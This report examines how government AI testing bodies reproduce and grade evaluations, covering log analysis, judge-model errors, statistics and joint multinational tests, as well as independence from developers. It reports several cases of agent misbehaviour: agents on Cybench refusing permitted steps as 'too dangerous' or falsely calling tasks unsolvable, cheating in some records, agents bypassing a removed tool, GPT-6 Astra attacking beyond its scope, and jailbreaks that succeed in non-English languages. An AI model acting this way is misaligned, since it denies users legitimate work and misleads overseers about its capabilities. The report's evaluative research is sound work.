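Even a complete record does not guarantee identical answers. A language model writes by choosing one token after another, and the temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should make answers repeatable, but the same prompt often still produces different ones.

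A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, partly because computers round as they add. They store numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Providers process many users' requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and a different batch size can change the order in which the chips add. The Network's guide names batching as a source of variation at temperature zero.

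These differences rarely matter, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of its answer then builds on that choice. If this happened once in 10,000 tokens, 86% of runs with 20,000 tokens would diverge somewhere. Agent runs also vary because of things like a slow connection or an updated software package.

### Using the logs

Full logs let people find mistakes long after a test is over. Researchers discovered only later that error messages in AgentHarm, the UK benchmark for malicious agent tasks, showed agents a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that they were being tested. Readers could not have found this mistake from the scores.

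*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), written by a team that includes AISI and CAISI staff, sets out a procedure for this kind of check. An analyst first decides what the analysis is for, collects the logs in a searchable database and reads some of them. The analyst then narrows the question to something countable, builds an automated scanner to find it, and checks the scanner against human labels before using the results.

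The researchers tried the procedure on Cybench, running each of the 40 tasks ten times. The scores were unexpectedly low. In some of the weak runs, they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because the models refused in many different ways. The team then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from an honest attempt to a complete refusal. The sorting also revealed agents that gave up after claiming that a task was unsolvable, so the researchers widened their definition of an indirect refusal. Without reviewing the transcripts, they might have reported that the agents were unable to do tasks they were only reluctant to do.

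Testers can't read every run, so they have to choose well. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also recommend reading some runs that the scanner did not flag, because that is the only way to learn what it misses.

Reproducing a test depends on complete logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, identifies missing context about instructions, actions or outcomes as the most common obstacle to log analysis. Before the main run, testers should do a small trial and check that a colleague can follow what happened from the log alone. They can't collect missing records once the developer has closed access.

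### Checking automated graders against people

In the Cybench example, the scanner's labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time across the four categories. Relying on one person's labels was reasonable here because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. For something more subjective, such as how harmful an answer is, Dubois and colleagues advise using several people, ideally without showing them the scanner's labels.

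When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench records. At that rate, 10,000 records would contain about 30 real cases. A scanner that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the other records would add about 100 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. People need to read the flagged runs before anyone reports a rate of cheating.

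Judge models that grade answers need the same kind of check. They can prefer longer answers and sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 answers right, but the judge rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The measured score will be about 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 76%, which excludes the true 80%.

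A modest amount of human grading can fix this. If people grade a random 200 of the answers and find that the judge's score is 7 points too low on average, the testers can add those 7 points to the overall score. The corrected result is 80%, but its margin of error grows from 3 points to about 5 because the correction is itself an estimate. The Network's guide recommends a technique of this kind, called prediction-powered inference. Testers have to repeat the human check when they change the judge model, even if the rubric stays the same.

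### How far apart two scores must be

ISED proposes that almost all evaluations report confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The simple formula used earlier gives 76% to 90%, but ISED's figures match the Wilson method, which is more accurate for high and low scores.

If someone repeated the test with different but similar questions, the range of scores to expect would be wider than the interval, because chance affects both sets of questions. ISED describes the two ranges as the same. A second team with 100 new questions would most likely score between about 73% and 93%, so a score of 73% would not mean that the first team had made a mistake. The second team's score would fall inside the first team's interval only about five times in six.

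ISED then compares the model with another that scores 87 out of 100. The four-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so ISED is right that this test gives little reason to prefer either model. By the formula given earlier for uplift studies, testers would need about 1,250 independent tasks per model to detect a true gap between 83% and 87% with 80% power. Reworded versions of the same 100 questions would not count as independent tasks.

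However, one model can be significantly better than another even when their intervals overlap. With 1,000 separate tasks for each model, a score of 83% has an interval of 80.7% to 85.3%, and a score of 87% has one of 84.9% to 89.1%. The intervals overlap, but the gap of 4 points has a margin of only 3.1, so the second model is very probably better. The margin for a gap is smaller than the sum of the two margins because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions. If each score has a margin of *m*, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 2*m*, but the difference is already significant at about 1.4*m*.

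Comparing the models task by task is usually much more efficient. Suppose both take the same 500 tasks and score 83% and 87%. The second model solves 35 tasks that the first one misses, and the first solves 15 that the second misses. On the other 450 they do equally well, so those tasks contribute nothing to the gap. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of tasks that only one of the models solves, the standard error of the gap is

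√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

or 1.4 points here. The true gap is therefore probably between 1 and 7 points. If the testers ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the margin would be 4.4 points and they could not rule out a tie.

With this much disagreement between the models, about 480 shared tasks would give 80% power, whereas separate sets would need 1,250 tasks per model. Testers can make this kind of comparison only if they save the result for each task, not just the average. Another team with the same tasks can then also see exactly where its results differ.

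### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A statistical model can take the pooling of results further. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST report numbered AI 800-3, tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. They used generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

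log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*,

where *p* is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, *a* is the language model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. With an ability of 1.5, it has an 82% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 62% chance on a question of difficulty 1. The analysis treats the questions as a sample from a wider population and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together.

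Keller and colleagues' central estimates of generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the benchmark, were close to those from simpler methods, but their intervals were narrower. The analysis can also reveal odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were especially difficult for the language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, according to NIST.

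The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. Testers can check some of them against the data, but if the questions are a poor sample of the wider population, a narrow interval will make the result look more reliable than it is. The approach suits a testing body that has run the same private tasks on many models, because its old results can help it interpret a short test of a new one. It is less useful to a team with a new benchmark and a single model.

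### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An average can also hide whether an agent would do the same thing twice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to CAISI's January draft on automated tests, criticises current benchmarks for hiding this. It draws on a study of 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and points out that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task can't do that task reliably.

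Two agents can both average 70% on 100 tasks in different ways. A steady agent always solves the same 70 and never the other 30, while an erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range of scores in a rerun | 70% | 61–79% |
| Tasks solved in all five of five tries | 70% | 17% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five tries | 70% | 99.8% |

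The steady agent's developer can study the 30 failures and either fix them or not use the agent for such tasks. The erratic agent could fail on any task. Two teams could also test it correctly and get different scores, such as 75% and 62%.

Researchers at Princeton want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they use five per task. They also recommend testing agents with reworded instructions, since agents that handle technical faults well can still fail when someone rewords a request. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

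People need consistent results from an agent they depend on. For misuse, where an attacker can retry, an erratic agent is more worrying than a consistent one with the same average success rate, because it can solve more tasks at least once. A testing body should report both the share of tasks that the agent solves every time and the share that it solves at least once, and state which matters for the decision.

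CAISI's draft, NIST AI 800-2, treats the number of tries as a setting to choose, recommends that evaluators consider reporting results for individual tasks, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University would make releasing them a condition of any serious safety evaluation of agents, which may be hard to reconcile with keeping test sets secret.

The draft of AI 800-2 does not appear to have become final by early December 2026, although comments closed on 31 March. In July the Network's guide still cited it as an initial public draft. Testers who follow AI 800-2 should therefore record which version they used, along with the rest of the set-up. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI asked for comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks.

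## What joint tests by several governments found

Giving several testing bodies the same model and the same questions is the most direct way to find out whether they can reproduce each other's results. The Network has run three joint exercises, linked to meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members were more interested in testing their methods than in testing the models. Only the first exercise produced scores from different institutes that outsiders can compare directly.

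### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the model's scores from these tests on two public benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to check whether the model makes up an answer.

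| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 4.9 points below the UK's and 6.5 below the US's, and chance can't explain gaps that large. The Network didn't define its error figures, but they match the standard errors for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. By the same formula, Singapore's first score has a standard error of 0.8 points, and each gap has a standard error of about 1 point. Even the smaller gap would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. This calculation overstates the probability, because it assumes that the teams used different questions, when all three used the same ones.

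The teams met weekly, shared their code and output logs, and read the transcripts together. They found they had used different token limits and different ways of extracting the final answer from the model's text. Such details can turn a right answer into a wrong one, since a program that looks for "1200" may reject "$1,200", and a tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. After the fix, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the mistakes in its first result came from the test set-up rather than the model.

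Singapore's corrected score is close to the US score, but this is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt would have been, because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once their numbers agree. The UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US score, which is about the largest gap that chance would explain if the teams had drawn separate questions. Because they used identical questions, a difference in method is more likely. The US and Singapore used the same eight worked examples in their prompts, and the UK apparently used different ones.

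On SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The US team spent extra time tuning its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. The scores measure how closely the model's answers match the reference answers, and each was correct for its own prompt. But if a government had set a threshold at 80, only the US result would have triggered a response. The exercise can't show which change caused the gap, because the US team changed the instructions and added written reasoning at the same time. The Network suggests reporting the range of scores across several prompting strategies, which would at least show readers how much the score depends on the prompt.

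These were easy conditions for reproducing a result. The questions and the model were public, the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, and the teams talked every week. Even so, one team's score was more than six points too low until the teams compared results and found the problem. Tests of agents are harder to make consistent across teams. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variance at each step.

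### Little replication in the later exercises

Nine of the ten members took part in the second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the US was the one member absent, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore's institute ran all the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the other institutes graded the answers in languages their staff knew.

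Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, to see whether a different computing environment would change the results. This was the best chance since the first exercise to learn whether one institute could reproduce another's score. But Vij and colleagues did not publish the institutes' scores side by side, and reported only that the preliminary repeat runs, three in English and two in Japanese, were "sufficiently consistent". They also anonymised the two models' results, so an outsider who reruns the test on Gemma 2 doesn't know which published score to compare with.

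The third exercise, by the same nine members, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyberattacks. For the cyber tests, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia agreed on a common baseline, then divided the work by each varying different settings. The report doesn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't replicate the tests.

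The appendices of the third report do contain some indirect evidence. National teams compared results in their own languages with the English ones, so several published figures for the same English runs. Canada's team gives Model A a pass rate of 57.1%, Korea's 59.5% and France's 60%. The gap is wider for Model B on 25 harmless but ambiguous tasks, where Japan's team reports 28% (seven tasks) and Australia's 12% (three). Japan's team warns that its model labels may not match the main report's, but most of its other English figures are close to Australia's.

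Seah and colleagues don't explain these differences. The teams may have treated unclassifiable cases differently or worked from different versions of the labels. Whatever the cause, institutes can publish different scores for the same outputs, so they need to share the final label for each task as well as the model's answers.

### How often judge models were wrong

Both later exercises compared judge models with human graders. In the second, human graders and one judge model each decided whether each answer was acceptable. They disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

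The judge model and human graders disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one test, a user asked whether they could use a lock of a named man's hair for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample had to contain and recommended consulting a professional. The judge model accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning. The human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

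A judge can rarely disagree with people and still miss many unacceptable answers, because most answers are acceptable and easy to grade. Japan's team published full counts for 400 answers from each model. For the first model, the judge disagreed with people about acceptability in only 10% of cases, but it missed 40 of the 81 answers that people found unacceptable. For the second model, it disagreed in less than 5% of cases but missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers.

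The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, but it let bad answers through. The Japanese team thought it was promising as a screening tool, which seems too generous, because a good screen catches nearly every bad answer even if it raises some false alarms. Testers could rely on this judge's rejections, but people would still have to read everything it accepted.

In the third exercise, two judge models, Model C and Model D, read complete records of what the agents did. They disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D. Both judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Some disagreements were about agents that started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed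 these agents for doing part of the task, while some judges passed them for not finishing it.

The higher rates probably reflect harder material, but the grading procedure had also changed. In the second exercise, graders could see the judge's verdict when they gave their own. In the third, the organisers kept the verdicts off the main grading sheet. People who see a verdict first may be more likely to agree with it, so the second exercise probably underestimated how often the judge was wrong.

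A judge's errors can also reverse a comparison. On the 25 ambiguous tasks in English, Japan's human graders passed Model A 68% of the time and Model B 28%. The judge they examined passed them 68% and 72% of the time, which turned Model A's 40-point lead into a 4-point deficit. The same judge was far too strict on tasks where hidden instructions were meant to make the agent leak information, passing Model A on 28% of them when people passed it on 84%. A single correction for the judge's average error would not fix either result, so testers need a human check for each model and each type of task.

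Human graders were also inconsistent. Korea's team reported significant disagreements among four reviewers in the second exercise, and reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. In a few cases, the judge model's verdict helped them reconsider. Farsi and Telugu each had only one grader. The Network published no overall rate of agreement between people grading the same answers, so it is unclear how much of the 18.9% disagreement in Japanese came from errors by the judge model.

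### Safeguards in other languages

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of the English results.

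The gaps on jailbreaks were much larger than these averages suggest. Japan's team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. With 251 attacks in each language, the margin of error for a gap is about 8 points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Korea's team examined 127 cases in which the model's answers differed in content between Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in the other 29.

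On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points. An institute would have missed the weakness to Japanese attacks if it had tested only in English, and could have missed the privacy problem if it had looked only for weaker safeguards in other languages.

The third exercise found no consistent ranking of languages for agents. Model B passed 35% of tasks in French and 24% in English, while Model A's pass rate was about 25 percentage points lower in Telugu than in English. In one fraud task, the user asked the agents to pose as a phone company and send a customer a fake link for changing a payment PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu.

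This test used 156 tasks in nine languages, which UK AISI reports as about 1,500 tasks. At a pass rate near 50%, a score on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The overall pass rate in Hindi was 3 points lower than in English, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Korea's team made a more precise comparison by matching the Korean and English results for each task. Of 239 pairs, 50 passed only in English and nine only in Korean. The gap is 17 percentage points, with a margin of about 6 under the formula for shared tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain it. However, people graded the two languages separately, and stricter grading in Korean may account for part of the gap.

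A model can also look safe because it isn't capable. Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. Canada's team thinks this is because the agents were worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as they improve in the language. In the second exercise, Telugu graders marked some answers as harmless only because the answers had nothing to do with the question. A testing body should therefore report separately how often a model refuses, how often it tries and fails, and how often it succeeds.

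Translating a prompt can change what it tests. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". Another prompt was meant to test copyright protection with T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, where the Cantonese graders were working. The models also often didn't answer in the language of the test. One replied to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its score is weak evidence of how safe its Telugu answers are. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

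### Test settings and faulty machines

The cyber tests in the third exercise used two open-weight models, E and F, and two public sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. Intercode, which has 79 tasks, was much easier for the models. CAISI, which did not take part in the exercise, had written the version of Cybench that the teams used. The agents had ten tries at each task and 2.5 million tokens per try.

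On Intercode, Model E succeeded on some tries and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and Model F did so for 57%. Two institutes that each ran the tasks once could therefore easily disagree about which ones a model can solve. Running more than five tries did little to reduce the uncertainty in the overall score.

Raising the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. On Cybench, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. This result applies only to these two models, since the UK institute later found that newer models can use far larger token budgets well.

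The tests of prompts and tools are less informative. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from either, but they tried only two variations of each. When they removed the tool for running Python programs, they left Python on the machine, and the agents often ran it from the command line. On Intercode, this raised Model E's token use 13-fold and Model F's 120-fold. The experiment therefore didn't measure how well the agents would do without Python.

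The report gives conflicting results on which model was affected by temperature. In the detailed analysis, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F was largely unaffected. The summary of findings gives the opposite result, with Model F declining, and UK AISI repeats this. The summary probably has the labels reversed, because several separate analyses in the report indicate that Model E declined.

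The difference may come from the settings rather than the models, because the teams ran Model F with extra limits that stopped it from choosing unlikely words and ran Model E without them. In a separate experiment on fraud and leaks, Korea's team tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on Model A's safety. A setting that matters in one test may not matter in another, so testers have good reason to try a few values on a small set of tasks first.

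Faults in the test machines may have affected the scores more than most of the settings. The researchers searched the Intercode transcripts and found signs of faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both agents failed all ten times. At least one agent couldn't download a file because of a network fault, although a person could open it in an ordinary browser.

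A fault that appears in a transcript didn't necessarily cause the failure. Some tasks had other solutions, and a message such as "timeout" may appear because the agent wrote a slow program. But the effect could be large. In the baseline runs for the prompt comparison, Model E solved about 68% of attempts and Model F about 57%. If the fault rates were the same there and every affected failure became a success, the scores would rise to about 72% and 74%, and Model F would overtake Model E. This is an extreme case, but it shows that two institutes could rank the same models differently because one had better-maintained machines.

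### No joint test of an unreleased model

None of the three exercises involved an unreleased frontier model, the kind of model for which a government is most likely to need a second opinion. The Network appears not to have run a fourth exercise, and the plans the AI Security Institute described in July 2026 were for more guidance. Guidance may well make tests more alike, but checking whether it has would require another joint test.

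AISI and CAISI are the obvious pair to run such a test because they have agreements with some of the same developers. They could test the same snapshot separately and exchange sealed scores before discussing them, so that neither could adjust its method to match the other's result. If the scores differed, they could compare logs, as the three institutes did in 2024.

Time would be the main difficulty. The first exercise took place over October and November with a public model, while some outside testers have had only a few days with an unreleased one. The two institutes would need to run their full protocols on an older public model beforehand and settle any differences in parsing, token limits and grading. They could then spend the short access period testing the new model instead of debugging each other's code.

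## Involving outsiders and staying independent

A second testing body may catch a parsing error that the first one missed, but its staff have similar training and may overlook the same harms. The multistakeholder principle is meant to bring in people with different knowledge, both during an assessment and when testers interpret the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also wants a range of stakeholders to help define which risks get priority, under its actionable principle. The commitment is weak because testers only have to consider outsiders' views and can do so without changing anything.

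### What outsiders add at each stage

In the invented case, a developer must decide whether to give everyone access to a model that is good at finding security flaws. Before the test, hospital managers could tell the testers how long a ward can run safely without its computers, which would help the testers judge how severe an attack would be. The managers don't need to know how a language model works. Civil society groups can raise harms that nobody on the technical staff has experienced, and the developer knows which abilities improved most during training.

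Developers, campaign groups and governments can each push a testing body towards the risks that suit them. A developer may prefer tests that its model will pass, and a campaign group may want its own subject to come first whatever the evidence. Governments have more influence than either. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report that staff at the US institute had instructions to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated.

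A testing body can drop a subject that matters to outsiders before anyone designs a test. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, describes a workshop that NIST held in November 2023 to prepare for the US institute. One proposed working group was on society and technology. Oduro, who works at the research organisation Data & Society, asked for civil society's concerns to feature in all the groups, because bias also affects evaluation and red-teaming. She writes that NIST did not do this and that the society group became one on safety and security. This is one participant's account, but it fits the institute's later focus on national security.

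Domain experts write tasks and judge answers during a test. Scale AI's policy chief told FedScoop that the company kept the questions in its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests. The people who write the questions are therefore a security risk, since they could leak them. Before a testing body hires a company to write questions, it should ask whether the company also sells data or services to the developers whose models will be tested. Developers can help testers avoid a faulty set-up, but they may also press for settings that make their model look better than it is.

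Outsiders may be most useful when testers interpret the results, but the Network's July 2026 guide omits that stage. When the UK institute explicitly ruled out internet access, GPT-6 Astra still carried out attacks beyond the intended scope in 2 of 500 simulated runs. A developer might consider that rate negligible, while volunteers who maintain the attacked software might find it alarming. Both views matter to a release decision, and technical staff have no special authority to choose between them.

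Other governments can say whether a result holds for their languages and laws, and can check one another's work, but they also have industries to protect. According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include assessing foreign models and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. That gives CAISI an interest in finding fault with Chinese models. Its findings may well be right, and because many of these models have open weights, testers in other countries can try to reproduce the findings.

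### The comments on CAISI's testing draft

CAISI's draft guidance on automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, was open for comment for 60 days. NIST encouraged all stakeholders to respond. Its examples were organisations that run evaluations and people who use the reports, such as business decision-makers and procurement specialists. It did not mention people whom a tested system might harm.

On the last day, 31 March 2026, 18 civil rights and civil society organisations sent a joint letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered potential buyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. If they choose the wrong thing, even a well-run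 test can miss the harms that matter most.

The coalition asked NIST to make these main changes:

- Evaluators should test for disparate treatment and disparate impact when a system will influence high-stakes decisions.
- They should record whether the benchmark they choose can detect such disparities.
- They should treat discriminatory output as a form of worst-case behaviour, and always assess it where civil rights law applies.
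- Systems used in areas such as housing, lending, employment and health care should meet higher standards, including separate results for each protected group and monitoring after release.
- Legal and compliance staff should help to set the objectives of a test.
- Evaluators should add human review, red-teaming and field tests to automated benchmarks.
- The guidance should recommend what to do when a test finds harm.
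- NIST and CAISI should put resources into public benchmarks for these areas, including tests for steering buyers by location.

Disparate treatment means giving different outputs for identical inputs, which a paired test like the one with identical CVs can reveal. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes and is harder to detect. A tool with no data on anyone's race could still produce unequal outcomes if it bases its recommendations on the buyer's current postcode, because many American cities remain segregated.

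Some of these requests don't suit AI 800-2, which is voluntary guidance, mostly about measuring capability, so CAISI can't use it to require anything. But others would improve almost any benchmark. When NFHA's staff checked the raw data by hand, they found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. They also warned that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which would prevent others from repeating the test.

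Researchers at Princeton asked for changes to the same two parts of the draft, on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, so that evaluators would measure reliability as well as accuracy. A technical group and a civil rights coalition both found the draft's advice on what to measure too narrow, for quite different reasons. CAISI therefore has good reason to revisit that advice, even if it rejects every specific request.

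Outsiders can't tell whether the letter has changed anything. NIST hadn't listed a final version of AI 800-2 by early December, and CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments on the draft, though it warned that they may be subject to public disclosure.

NIST has been more open in other consultations. In a notice about an outline for a testing standard, NIST (2025) said that submissions would become part of the public record. Public filings let outsiders check what people asked for. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in filings from a consultation on agent security, such as limiting agents' access to tools and being able to undo their actions.

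The coalition's main request probably has little chance under the current administration. In the month of the letter, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed the White House's instruction to take diversity, equity and inclusion out of the AI risk framework. NIST could still reject the request openly by publishing a table with each request, the decision and a one-line reason. The table would take a few days to write and would let people see whether CAISI had considered their views. CAISI should judge requests by their arguments rather than by the number of letters, because a trade association can easily get fifty members to send the same text.

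NIST also consults through events and membership groups. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents drew more than 400 people, including some from civil society. Guidance on incidents in training and testing followed in October, and a task group in a NIST consortium gave feedback on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A large workshop is good for finding problems, while a small group is better suited to checking details. But if only the small group sees the draft, the testers will hear mainly from organisations that can spare staff for regular meetings.

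### Taking part when the material is secret

A testing body can get security clearance for a few outside experts, who can then read the tasks and transcripts and challenge the testers' conclusions. This works well for tests on chemistry or hacking. But clearance takes time and favours people who have already worked for the government or its contractors, so it is unlikely to bring in many nurses or people from tenants' groups.

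An advisory panel can draw on a wider range of people. In the invented case, the testing body might appoint a hospital manager, a security engineer, a civil rights lawyer and a few others. They would sign confidentiality agreements and read the report with the details of the attacks removed. They would then publish a page on whether the public summary was fair, including any dissent. The testing body could remove secrets from that page but not criticism. The main drawback is the time this takes, so the body would have to appoint the panel before the developer grants access to the model.

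Outsiders can also contribute tests. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which data providers submit original datasets and tasks, and NIST measures how leading models perform on them in a closed environment. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme is open to organisations and individuals who accept its rules. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety. A fair-housing group could submit a housing test if NIST added that subject. Keeping the questions secret protects them from ending up in models' training data, but it also stops critics from checking whether they are fair, so somebody other than the provider should review them.

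Testers can often consult people who may be harmed without showing them secret material. Before the test, they can describe a few scenarios and ask which outcomes would be intolerable. A hospital manager, for example, can judge whether a two-day outage is acceptable without learning how an attacker would cause it. After the test, the testers can give these people a summary of what kind of harm is possible, who is exposed and what the developer has changed.

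### Whether independence should be a seventh principle

The six principles do not include independence, and the 2024 joint statement uses the word "independent" only for the third-party evaluators who should be able to replicate an assessment. Consulting outsiders is not a substitute for independence, because a testing body can consult widely and still let a minister or a developer rewrite its findings.

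There are reasonable arguments against adding independence as a principle. Testing bodies belong to governments, and elected politicians should decide how much to spend on testing and which risks come first. Full independence from developers would also make testing harder, because testers need access to developers' models and often need to hire their former employees. And if other teams can reproduce a result, the first team's motives matter less.

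That last argument fails for the most important tests. Outsiders can't reproduce a test that uses an unreleased model or classified tasks, so they have to trust the people who ran it. Suppose testers consult widely, document their work thoroughly and send their report to a minister's office, where an official deletes the most worrying paragraph. None of the six principles clearly forbids this if the material is classified.

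It would therefore be worth adding a narrow seventh principle that nobody with a stake in a test result may alter the findings or punish the testers for them. Governments could still set priorities and decide how to respond to results. The principle would have to cover both developers and governments, because a testing body that is independent of one can still depend entirely on the other.

### Ties to developers

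Developers can gain influence over the private evaluators that work alongside government bodies, even without paying them. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, says AI companies don't pay it for its work, but do give it access to their products without charging for all the computing it uses. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one METR project had close personal relationships with company employees.

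Ordinary business ties can also affect independence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship. The two firms did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. Deeper access should make the evaluators better informed, but Accenture may hesitate to publish a finding that hurts sales of a product it promotes.

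Several evaluators now follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. In one AEF-1 disclosure, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio reported that it got four business days with Astra, though OpenAI had agreed to five. At least 20 are often necessary, according to the standard. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a result, although it can't give testers more time or remove a conflict. Government testing bodies could publish the same information about their own tests.

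A ban on everyone with ties to the industry would exclude too many experts. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked for the British government on AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. A better rule might let former employees of a developer join a testing body but keep them away from that developer's models for two years. Even this rule could leave a small team with nobody to run a specialised test, and the body might have to borrow someone from another government.

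### CAISI's leaders and the White House

The US government has handled one such tie much less predictably. In April 2026 it pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Past work for a developer is a real conflict of interest, but the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, and some officials thought the dispute was why he was removed, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A published rule on former employees would have made it easier to tell whether the removal was political.

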